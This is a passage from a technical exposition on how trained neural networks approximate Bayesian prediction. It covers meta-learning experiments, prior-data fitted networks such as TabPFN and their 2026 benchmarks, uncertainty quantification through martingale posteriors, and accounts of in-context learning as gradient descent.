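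An exact predictor has to average over every possible arrangement of switches. One of the priors in the study, partition tree weighting, puts a switch halfway through the sequence with probability 1/2. If there is one, each half has its own switch in the middle with probability 1/2, and so on. For 256 symbols, this allows about 2 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements, but an efficient algorithm can compute the average exactly. Another prior, LIN, allows a switch after any symbol and also has a practical exact algorithm.

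Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs, from ten random starts each, and tested them on 10,000 new sequences of the training length. On LIN data, every run matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. On partition-tree data, the best run of each kind came close to the optimum, with the plain recurrent network slightly worse, but typical runs of some designs were less reliable. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and did as well as a predictor given the position of every switch.

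The networks also learned the specific assumptions of their training prior. Genewein and colleagues tested them on segments of uniformly random length, which neither prior describes correctly. Networks trained on LIN data had almost the same loss as the LIN algorithm. Those trained on partition-tree data did slightly better than the partition-tree algorithm, though this advantage seemed smaller for networks that had matched the algorithm more closely in training.

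These results show that a network can approximate an average over far more hypotheses than it could list. But they cover only binary data and priors with an already known efficient exact algorithm.

### Data from random programs

The largest prior of this kind, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, covers every computable pattern. It feeds random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and treats the output as the data. A program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, so a particular 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a particular 20-bit one. Solomonoff induction forecasts by averaging over all programs that fit the data so far. The bound on excess loss derived earlier limits its total loss on the output of an ℓ-bit program to ℓ bits.

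Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained LSTMs and transformers on data from universal Turing machines to test the limits of meta-learning. They conclude that these data are valuable for training and can teach networks universal prediction strategies. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, so nobody can measure how far a network is from the Bayesian optimum under this prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's argument that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. Even if a network trained on these data predicts well, it may not be close to Solomonoff's optimum.

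Grau-Moya and colleagues could make an exact comparison on simpler data from context-tree sources, where the number of earlier bits that affect the next one varies. For example, the probability of a one might always be 0.9 after a one, but after a zero it might also depend on the bit before the zero. An algorithm called context-tree weighting averages over all such rules up to a given length. According to Feder and Urbanke, the transformers and LSTMs reached the same loss as this algorithm.

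### The gap in bits

Feder and Urbanke made the most detailed measurements, using transformers and six kinds of source. They report regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the current source exactly. The gap to the Bayesian optimum is therefore the transformer's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's.

For coins, the gap is barely measurable. Over 256 predictions, it totalled 0.0017 ± 0.0013 bits for a two-layer transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and −0.0002 ± 0.0014 bits for one trained on uniformly distributed biases. Sampling error can make a measured gap negative. On coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with the 2.290-bit difference given earlier for the Bayesian predictors.

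The other sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Each sequence gets a new table of these probabilities, with one row for each current symbol. To make a row, the program draws L random probability vectors, multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to 1. With L = 0, all symbols are equally likely, and as L grows, a few symbols get most of the probability.

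The sources differ in the structure that a predictor can exploit. With a known encoding, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair, such as a colour and a shape, and the two parts change independently. A predictor that uses this independence has to estimate 112 free probabilities instead of 4,032. With a hidden encoding, each sequence assigns 16 symbols to pairs in a new way. In the uniform-base source, the rows share only the value of L. In the shared-base source, the program also multiplies every row by one common list of symbol frequencies, so the data in one row help to estimate the others. Each sequence in the pooled source comes from one of the three 64-symbol sources, chosen at random.

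The table gives the largest gap, in bits per symbol, that Feder and Urbanke found at any measured context length. Two values are from separate training runs.

| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 0.124 | 0.044, 0.049 (four layers) |
| Hidden encoding | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.025, 0.022 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.037, 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.007, 0.005 (eight layers) |
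| Pooled, first four symbols only | 0.020, 0.019 | 0.008, 0.007 (four layers) |

Most of these gaps shrink as the context grows. With the known encoding, even the two-layer network is within 0.01 bits of the optimum after 1,024 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also compared how many symbols the two predictors needed to reduce their regret to a given level. The transformer needed the same number in six of twelve comparisons and about a fifth more in the other six.

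### Structure that small networks miss

The hidden encoding provides the clearest case of a network falling short of the Bayesian optimum. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over all 259,459,200 ways of assigning the symbols to pairs. By the earlier bound, not knowing the assignment can add at most log₂ 259,459,200 = 27.95 bits to its loss over a whole sequence. The measured increase was 27.5 bits over 1,024 predictions, close to this maximum.

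| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 |
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 |
| Bayesian, exact | – | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks do about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, so they gain little or nothing from the hidden structure. Training them on four times as many sequences helps only slightly. The eight-layer networks nearly reach the optimum, and doubling their training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences still reduced the gap, in one run from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The two four-layer runs differ widely, so chance in training has a large effect at that size.

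Feder and Urbanke suggest that the task needs several stages. A network has to count what follows each symbol, then compare the counts to work out which symbols belong together, and only then predict. This would explain why two layers are too few, but Feder and Urbanke did not look inside the networks to check.

They also summarise their largest models' gaps as less than 0.01 bits per symbol. For the hidden encoding, that is true after 1,024 symbols but not after 256, when the eight-layer networks still had gaps of 0.025 and 0.022 bits. After 256 symbols, the data rule out many encodings but leave more than one plausible, so the correct forecast is a complicated average. With much less data, the forecast stays close to the prior, and with much more, a single encoding dominates.

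### Four tests beyond the learning curve

A transformer could match the Bayesian predictor's average loss and still respond differently from it in particular situations. Feder and Urbanke therefore calculated how the Bayesian predictor should behave in four further tests, then gave the transformers the same tests without retraining them.

In one test, they shuffled the 64 labels of the known encoding, so that symbols no longer stood for the pairs they had represented in training. The two parts, as the predictor reads them, then no longer change independently. A predictor that assumes they do will never use the information that links them, however long the sequence is. Its regret approaches

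H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U and V are the two parts of the current symbol, U′ and V′ are those of the next, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. For sources with L = 4, this limit is 2.237 bits, and the two-layer transformer had a regret of 2.309 bits after 1,024 symbols. A fairer comparison is with the Bayesian predictor at the same length, which had 2.299. With the original labels, both had less than 0.07. The match was poorer early on. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the Bayesian value, and the four-layer networks' about 0.06.

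Another test changed the source partway through. After 256 symbols, one or both parts of the pair began to follow a new table. Log loss adds over independent parts, so two changes should increase the Bayesian predictor's regret by twice as much as one. For the transformer, two changes increased regret by 0.350 bits after 1,024 symbols, compared with 0.345 bits for twice the increase from one change. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The total regret is stronger evidence that the transformer behaves like the Bayesian predictor. When both tables changed, it was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor. These values are more than six times the regret without a change, even though 768 symbols had passed since the tables changed. Neither predictor accounts for changes in the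 source, whereas the networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on switching sources adapt quickly.

The remaining two tests used sources from the training family. The first measured predictions after symbols that had just appeared for the first time, so the context held no record of what follows them. In the shared-base source, the other rows still help. With L = 1 and 64 symbols of context, the Bayesian forecast's loss was 0.799 bits lower than a uniform forecast's, and the transformer's was 0.793 bits lower, averaged over only 59 sequences. In the uniform-base source, where the other rows don't help, the transformer correctly made an almost uniform forecast. The second test showed that simply counting how often each symbol has occurred would not explain the transformer's results. In the shared-base source with L = 8, the loss of a predictor based on such counts was 0.211 bits higher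 than the Bayesian predictor's, while the transformer's was only 0.012 bits higher.

The last test examined copying, in which a predictor sees a symbol return and raises the probability of whatever followed it before. In the shared-base source with L = 0, all rows are identical, so copying cannot help and looking for repeated patterns only adds errors. With a higher L, copying helps once the context is long enough. To measure this benefit, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on sequences whose symbols they had shuffled, and compared its loss with that of the ordinary one. With L = 3 and 64 symbols of context, having the symbols in their original order reduced the transformer's loss by 0.263 ± 0.028 bits and the Bayesian predictor's by 0.262 ± 0.027. With L = 0, it slightly increased both losses.

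### Where the agreement weakens

Agreement with the Bayesian predictor was less consistent for coins outside the training prior. Feder and Urbanke tested the transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 with a coin whose bias was 0.4. The Bayesian predictor puts almost all its posterior probability on 0.2, and after 256 flips its regret was 0.151 bits, compared with 0.130 for the transformer. When the bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips, the two regrets differed by as much as 0.174 bits during the transition. The transformer trained on uniformly distributed biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian counterpart on the same sequences.

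Training on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 almost never includes a long sequence with about 40 per cent heads, so such a sequence is one of the rare contexts discussed earlier. With uniformly distributed biases, every number of heads is equally likely, so the network trains on all of them. The transformer's forecasts for the 0.4 coin were better than the Bayesian ones, which is possible because that coin lies outside the prior.

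Feder and Urbanke list several limits of their experiments. All the sources are artificial, with at most 64 symbols, and the largest transformer has 26 million parameters. Some of the smaller networks were trained only once, and every shared-base test used the same steepness for the common symbol frequencies. For the hidden encoding and the shared base, the eight-layer networks also had more training and a different learning-rate schedule than the basic two-layer ones. The two-layer networks with extra training show that the amount of data does not explain the improvement on the hidden encoding, but the experiments do not fully separate the effects of size and schedule.

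## How can a network be trained to predict under a prior that we choose?

We can write a program that generates artificial datasets and train a network to predict held-out labels in them. The program acts as the prior, and the trained network approximates Bayesian prediction under it in a single forward pass. The work in the previous section mostly used artificial data sources with known solutions so that researchers could check their networks. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) use the same kind of training to make predictions on real data, and their priors can be ones for which nobody can compute exact predictions.

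### From a sampler to a predictor

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. It starts with a sampler, a program that draws a task from the prior and then a dataset from that task. For linear regression, the sampler draws a random weight vector and some inputs, then computes the outputs and adds a little noise.

Training splits each generated dataset at random into labelled examples D and queries whose labels it hides. The network receives D and the inputs of the queries, and gradient descent lowers

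loss = −Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ, D)

where i runs over the queries and q is the network's forecast. The program then draws new datasets and repeats the step. As derived earlier, the forecast that minimises this loss is the posterior predictive distribution. To use the trained network, we put a real dataset in the place of D and leave the weights as they are.

A PFN needs only a program that can generate data, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference need formulas for the model's probabilities. For handwritten characters, Müller and colleagues used a sampler that draws random straight lines, written in 55 lines of code. After some further training on real characters, the network did about as well as the best existing methods on a hard version of a standard test.

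Müller and colleagues changed the transformer in two ways. First, they left out the position codes that transformers for text give each item, because the order of the rows in a dataset carries no information. The order of the examples in D therefore doesn't affect any forecast. This alone does not make the network exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, which also requires that multiplying successive forecasts give the same joint probability whatever order the outcomes are predicted in.

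Leaving out positions makes it hard for the network to count. Attention takes a weighted average of the examples, which loses the number of identical items, as averaging did in Edwards and Storkey's network. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in *Position*, a paper arguing for PFNs, that the original architecture fails on a coin that has only landed heads. Under a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads should rise from 0.667 after one head to 0.917 after ten, but the network cannot distinguish one head from ten. The problem matters less for continuous measurements, which are rarely identical. A later PFN for tables works around it by adding columns of random noise to make identical rows distinct.

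The other change is that, for numerical outputs, the network gives a probability to each of a set of bins covering the possible values, so its forecast looks like a bar chart. Müller and colleagues choose the bin edges so that every bin is equally probable under the prior. If the outputs had a standard normal distribution and there were ten bins, the edges above zero would be at 0.25, 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28, with narrower bins where outputs are more common. If the outputs have no limit, half of a bell curve replaces the last bar on each side. With enough bins, the forecast can approximate almost any shape, including the two separate peaks in the sensor example, which a single normal distribution could not represent.

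### Tests against other Bayesian methods

Müller and colleagues first tested the network on Gaussian processes with fixed settings, because their forecasts can be computed exactly. With two data points, the network's mean and confidence bounds were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples with several inputs, the network's loss was also close to the loss of the exact forecasts, and the gap shrank as the network trained on more datasets.

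In practice, we don't know the right settings, such as how quickly the function varies. A full Bayesian forecast averages over all possible settings, and this average has no formula. Training a network to approximate this forecast requires only one extra line in the sampler, which draws the settings before the function. Müller and colleagues compared the resulting network with two standard approximations. One fits a single best value for each setting, and the other, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method called NUTS, samples many values.

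The exact forecast is unknown here, but we can still compare how close the methods come to it, because the method with the lowest expected log loss is also the closest. The PFN had the lowest loss. It was more than 200 times faster than fitting the settings and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS, not counting its training, which is needed only once per prior.

They then tried a prior over the weights of small neural networks. Variational inference took 1,000 times as long as the PFN to reach the same loss, and NUTS took 10,000 times as long.

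### A prior for tables

Tables suit this method because many are small and their columns mean different things from one table to the next, which makes it hard to transfer knowledge between them. For about two decades, the strongest predictors on tables were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost and CatBoost are two popular versions.

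Müller and colleagues tested a PFN on about twenty real tables, with only 30 labelled rows each. Its prior covered neural networks of many different designs. The PFN beat XGBoost on 12 tables, tied on 2 and lost on 7. It completed the whole benchmark in 13 seconds, while XGBoost took about 21 hours, presumably mostly to search for good settings. Müller and colleagues had adjusted the prior using six other real tables, so it reflected some real data as well as beliefs held in advance.

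TabPFN, a PFN built for tables, followed. According to the review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the prior of the first version combined neural networks with structural causal models, and that of the next version relied on causal models. A structural causal model computes each variable from its direct causes plus noise. We can draw it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.

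*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the second version's sampler. The sampler first draws the size and difficulty of a dataset, then grows a random graph of variables. It assigns each arrow a random function, which may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories. To make a row, it feeds random noise into the variables that have no causes and computes all the others from them. It picks some variables as columns and one as the label, and discards the rest. Finally, it may distort the values, round them or delete some.

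The label can sit anywhere in the graph, so a column may be one of its causes or one of its effects. Sometimes the graph has separate pieces, and columns from a different piece than the label are unrelated to it, which trains the network to ignore them. The network never receives the graph. If it approximates the posterior predictive distribution, its prediction averages over all the graphs and functions that could have produced the table.

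Training used around 100 million such datasets and took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Hollmann and colleagues then tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0.

| Method | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |
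| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |

The default TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds on average for classification and beat methods that had four hours for tuning. With half the rows, it did as well as default CatBoost with all of them. The rescaling can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN also won on most individual datasets. Its main practical weakness was prediction speed. A single new prediction took 0.2 seconds on a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

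This is strong evidence that the method predicts well, but we don't know how closely TabPFN's predictions match the exact Bayesian predictions under its prior, because nobody can compute those.

### Tabular models at the end of 2026

The limits on table size have risen quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report of the company that develops TabPFN, gives these figures.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters, classification |
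|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, first version | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (in *Nature*) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The credit-risk review lists smaller limits of 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5 and 200 columns for TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 came out in May 2026 and TabPFN-3.5 in September.

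Several rival models also train mainly on synthetic tables. *TabICLv2* describes an open model with a new data generator. Google has TabFM, and NVIDIA (2026) presented Kumo Tabular in late September. Amazon's Mitra-v2 mixes causal models with tree-based generators. According to the *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026), the model matches TabFM with about a twentieth of the parameters and clearly beats TabPFN-3.

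It is hard to say which model is best. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leaderboard usually used to compare them, which covers 51 datasets and is still updated. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first there, 84 rating points ahead of TabFM, which on the usual scale means winning about 62 per cent of comparisons against it. Two months later, Amazon's *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that its model leads among single models on the same leaderboard. The report compares Mitra-v2 with TabPFN-3 but not with TabPFN-3.5, so it does not show which of the two leading models is better.

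Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) adds that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN help run TabArena, though it reports no sign of anything improper. It recommends TALENT, a separate collection of 300 datasets. Prior Labs also reports first place on it.

These models are weaker when the new rows differ systematically from the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, some of which test predictions for a later period or for a group, such as a hospital, that is missing from the training rows. Openly available foundation models did well up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional methods beat them on larger or grouped data. Prior Labs ranks TabPFN-3.5 first overall on this benchmark, but acknowledges that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on the large, grouped and time-ordered datasets. Their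 lead on the grouped and time-ordered datasets largely disappears when Prior Labs excludes the large tables.

Outside users report more mixed results than the developers do. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models predicted best as a family, but trees and tuned neural networks remained competitive and often won when computing time was limited. In *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026), TabFM forecast changes in company earnings more accurately than every other model tested, though only on a single task. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no such advantage in medicine. PFNs and their relatives are now a sensible first choice for small and medium-sized tables, but a careful user would still try a tuned alternative.

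### What a forecast leaves out

A PFN gives the distribution of the next label but no posterior over parameters. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 3 of 4 flips and another in 199 of 298. Under a uniform prior, Laplace's rule gives a forecast of 2/3 for both, but the posterior over the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.18 for the first coin and 0.03 for the second. More flips could change the first forecast a great deal and the second hardly at all, and this difference can't be recovered from the forecast of 2/3 alone.

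*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) argues that an extra step is needed because a PFN's forecast mixes the randomness of the outcome with uncertainty about the process behind it, and nobody can separate the two from the forecast alone. A PFN can therefore give a range for the price of one house, but not for the average price of all houses with the same features.

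### Training a network to output the posterior

One remedy is to change what the network predicts. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) generate datasets paired with the hidden parameters that produced them. A TabPFN-style encoder processes each dataset, and a second network samples the parameters.

The second network learns by flow matching, a technique from image generation. A random point is drawn from a normal distribution and moved along a path, with the network using the dataset to set its direction and speed at each moment. Training adjusts these so that the end points of many paths are distributed like the posterior. Different starting points can end in different places, so the method can represent posteriors with several peaks and complicated dependencies between parameters.

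Reuter and colleagues tested the method on generalised linear models, which extend linear regression to outputs such as counts and categories, and on two models with hidden groups or factors. On real and synthetic data, its samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard and accurate sampling method, and better than those from several kinds of variational inference.

The remedy works only if the user can interpret the parameters. A posterior for a regression coefficient is useful because the user knows what the coefficient means. In TabPFN's prior, however, the hidden quantity is a random graph with a random function on every arrow, and a posterior over such graphs would be hard to produce and even more difficult to interpret.

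### Recovering uncertainty from repeated prediction

The other remedy leaves the network as it is and reconstructs a posterior from its forecasts. In the coin example from an earlier section, the predictor repeatedly draws a flip from its own forecast and adds it to the sequence. Each run settles at a value, and the values from many runs form a posterior, which statisticians call a martingale posterior. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, class this approach as a "post-Bayes" method because the user supplies a predictor instead of a prior and a likelihood.

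Nagler and Rügamer see two obstacles to doing this with a PFN. Transformers tend to violate the martingale property, so the average forecast may drift as the network adds its own data. The procedure is also slow. One pass over n rows takes time proportional to n², so generating N further rows one by one takes time proportional to N³.

They therefore run the PFN only once, to get its forecast for a chosen input. They then repeatedly draw a label from the current forecast and use a simple formula to move the forecast slightly towards that label. The formula has the martingale property by construction, and they prove that the forecasts converge. In simulations with known posteriors, they report getting well-calibrated intervals within seconds.

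The intervals also depend on a step size that does not come from the PFN's prior. Laplace's rule has the same form as their formula: after n flips, the next flip moves the forecast by 1/(n + 3) of the distance to the result. Under a prior worth fifty imaginary heads and fifty imaginary tails, the fraction is only 1/(n + 101). A stronger prior therefore means smaller steps, and smaller steps make the final values spread less. Nagler and Rügamer set the steps from the number of rows and columns, not from the network, so two PFNs with the same forecast but very different priors would get the same interval.

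*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) uses TabPFN repeatedly to extend a table of data. The method picks the inputs of an existing row at random, draws a label for them from TabPFN's forecast and adds the new row to the table. After adding many rows, it estimates the quantity of interest, such as a regression coefficient, from the enlarged table. Repeating the whole process gives a distribution for that quantity. In most of the paper's tests, sets based on this distribution with a stated probability of containing the true value did contain it about that often.

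TabPFN seems to violate the martingale property in these experiments too. Ng and colleagues respond that the property is sufficient but not necessary for a well-defined posterior, and they instead check whether the estimates stabilise as the table grows. This is a reasonable practical test, but they have no proof that the estimates converge, and good coverage on the tested problems does not show that the result is the posterior under TabPFN's prior. Nagler and Rügamer add that methods of this type are orders of magnitude slower than their own.

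The martingale property requires only that the average forecast stay the same. The standard deviation of the forecasts can change, and it tends to fall on average even for an exact Bayesian. For the box with 0.8 and 0.2 coins, the forecast after one head has a standard deviation of 0.466, and after one more generated flip the average is 0.448. In a small test for their position paper, Müller and colleagues let a PFN generate data and found that the average standard deviation of its forecasts fell over the first few steps. They took this as a violation of the martingale property, but exact Bayesian forecasts also tend to show such a fall, so it is not evidence against the network.

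### Is this the future of Bayesian prediction?

Müller and colleagues argue in the position paper that PFNs will come to dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. Computing power for training networks is growing fast, while many fields gain little new data. A PFN uses that computing power to make better predictions from small datasets. Researchers can also use priors that other methods could not handle, such as random causal graphs, because they can specify a prior by generating examples from it. Müller and colleagues limit their claim to prediction and accept that older methods still dominate Bayesian inference in general. They also expect that very large problems such as language modelling will not need a Bayesian treatment.

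Events since then have largely supported them for small tables. They also say that training on synthetic data rules out leakage, because the model cannot have memorised the answers to its tests. Huang gives the same reason for trusting TabFM's forecasts of company earnings. Synthetic data do prevent a model from memorising individual test records, but knowledge of the tests can still enter through the design of the prior. For example, Prior Labs tuned the prior of TabPFN-3.5 towards grouped data, wide tables and columns with very many categories, which are among the weaknesses BeyondArena had exposed.

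The more serious objections concern the prior itself. In a conventional model, the prior is a formula that a critic can read and dispute, but TabPFN's prior is defined only implicitly, by a long program that generates datasets. We can draw datasets from it, but we cannot easily compute the probability of a given table or tell whether the prior leaves out a kind of relationship that matters in, say, medicine. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly treated the prior as one component of a model and rarely studied it separately.

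Outsiders often cannot generate the datasets used to train these models. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the priors of current models but could reproduce or approximate only four generators. TabPFN's training code is not public, and the description of TabFM's data is not detailed enough to reproduce it. For the four generators, they summarised each dataset by 21 properties, such as the share of missing values and the strength of the relationships between columns, and checked how many real datasets were close to at least one synthetic dataset. TabICLv2's generator had the highest coverage, at 57.9 per cent of TabArena's classification datasets, and an approximate reconstruction of another generator covered none.

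Models with better coverage tended to predict better, but this was mostly because TabICLv2 ranked first in both coverage and prediction. The models also differ in architecture and training. It remains unclear how much of a PFN's success comes from a realistic prior. Work that Zhao and colleagues cite found that a network can generalise after training on tasks made from a single real table, much as networks trained on one formal language did in the dispute over MAML.

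Even if the prior were fully public, we could not work out from it exactly what the network will predict. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study by Klötergens and others, who found that the tabular models they tested generally make forecasts that cannot all come from one coherent joint distribution. If so, those forecasts are not exactly Bayesian under any prior, including the intended one. A user who doubts an answer from Markov chain Monte Carlo can run the sampler for longer, but running the same PFN again on the same input does not improve its forecast.

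The final objection is that the prior is hard to change after training. A statistician with a separate prior can simply replace it, as in the earlier example of the mint. To change an assumption in TabPFN v2's prior, she would have to edit the sampler and train the network again, and the original training took about 2,700 hours of graphics-card time. Users of a standard TabPFN can add data or continue its training on similar tables, but they cannot remove an individual assumption. Müller and colleagues suggest training a network that accepts a description of the prior as part of its input, which a later section covers.

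## What does the network compute when it predicts like a Bayesian?

Researchers have worked out the computation only for small networks and simple tasks, and it varies between them. Attention layers trained on linear regression can run a form of gradient descent on the examples in their context. Transformers trained on sequences generated by a hidden state represent the posterior over that state in their activations, and in some experiments, replacing it with a different posterior changed the predictions accordingly. These findings are compatible because gradient descent on a suitable objective converges to the posterior mean.

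### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in its input, and every layer adds to it. An attention layer adds a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from other positions. To set the weights, it compares a query from the current position with a key from each of the others. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

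Two papers from late 2022 proposed that trained transformers use these parts to run a learning algorithm on the context. The simpler construction is that of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take a linear model that predicts w·x and starts with w = 0. One gradient step of size a on the average squared error, (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)², gives w = (a/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

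(a/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is an attention layer with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values, except that it uses the products xᵢ·x directly as weights. Standard attention first applies a softmax, which makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. With a suitable step size, a single step gives the Bayesian estimate for the three insects, as it did in MAML.

A network with more layers can take more steps. Its weights are fixed, so each layer subtracts the latest change in the prediction from the outputs stored in the context, and the next layer works on what remains.

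Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution by training a single linear attention layer on noise-free regression tasks, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. The strongest evidence was that averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones, after a simple rescaling, produced a network with the same loss as either set alone. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

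The match is weaker for more realistic networks. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. With five separate layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the loss, so the only evidence for a match there is in the predictions. Adding the softmax and other standard components weakened the match further.

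*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed the single-layer result. They proved that the best linear attention layer for such linear regression tasks takes one gradient step, in general after multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. But the best single layer can be far from Bayesian. With ten independent standard normal inputs and ten noise-free examples, its error is 52 per cent of the outputs' variance. A Bayesian predictor would have no error, because ten such examples determine the ten weights exactly.

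### Descent towards the posterior mean

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied standard transformers with up to 16 layers. They proved that a transformer can take gradient steps or update a ridge regression solution one example at a time. They then compared trained networks with textbook methods on regression with eight inputs. When the data were noisy, the ridge predictor that best matched the networks was always the one with the Bayesian penalty, whose prediction is the posterior mean.

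On noise-free data, the best match depended on depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to ordinary least squares. When there are fewer examples than inputs, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the deep networks' predictions matched those of the smallest such vector. These are also the Bayesian predictions for noise-free data under a normal prior centred on zero, so greater depth brought the networks closer to Bayesian prediction.

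One network can fit both accounts, as the example of the three insects shows. Their lengths were 6, 2 and 5 cm above the prior mean. Suppose each layer takes a step of size 0.2 on the ridge objective, ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w)² + ½ (4/9) w². Starting from zero, the first three layers move the estimate to 2.60, 3.41 and 3.66 cm above the prior mean, and further layers bring it to the posterior mean of 3.77. The gradient-descent account describes a way to reach the answer that the Bayesian account specifies. A shallow network could run gradient descent without getting close to that answer, although stopping early can itself act like a prior, as it does in MAML.

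Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small models that try to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered Xᵀy, the sum of the inputs weighted by their outputs, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Both gradient descent and the ridge formula use Xᵀy to compute the weights, so this order does not distinguish between them. A successful probe also does not show that later layers use the quantity it recovers. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

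### Where the accounts come apart

The accounts' predictions are the same for linear regression with a normal prior and normal noise, so other problems are better for telling the accounts apart.

If the prior is not normal, the posterior mean is generally not a linear function of the outputs. Suppose the weight w is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and we see one example with input 1, output y and noise variance 1. The posterior mean of w is tanh(y), whereas ridge regression with the same prior variance gives y/2.

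| Observed y | Posterior mean | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.50 |

If gradient descent on squared error starts from zero and uses fixed step sizes, doubling the outputs doubles its prediction, however many steps it takes. It therefore cannot produce the middle column. A network that does must either add a nonlinear step or run gradient descent on a different objective.

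Another test is whether the network computes the predictive variance. For the insects, one run of gradient descent gives 3.8 cm but not the forecast's variance of 5.2. Squared loss does not train a network to compute this variance, so the test needs a different loss. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a loss that is minimised by the posterior mean and covariance together, but they study how accurate the outputs are, not how the network computes them.

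Mixtures of task families are harder still. If half the tasks are linear and half are periodic, the Bayesian forecast averages a linear and a periodic prediction, weighted by how well each family explains the context. Gradient descent within each family would give the two predictions but not the weights.

### A construction for the whole forecast

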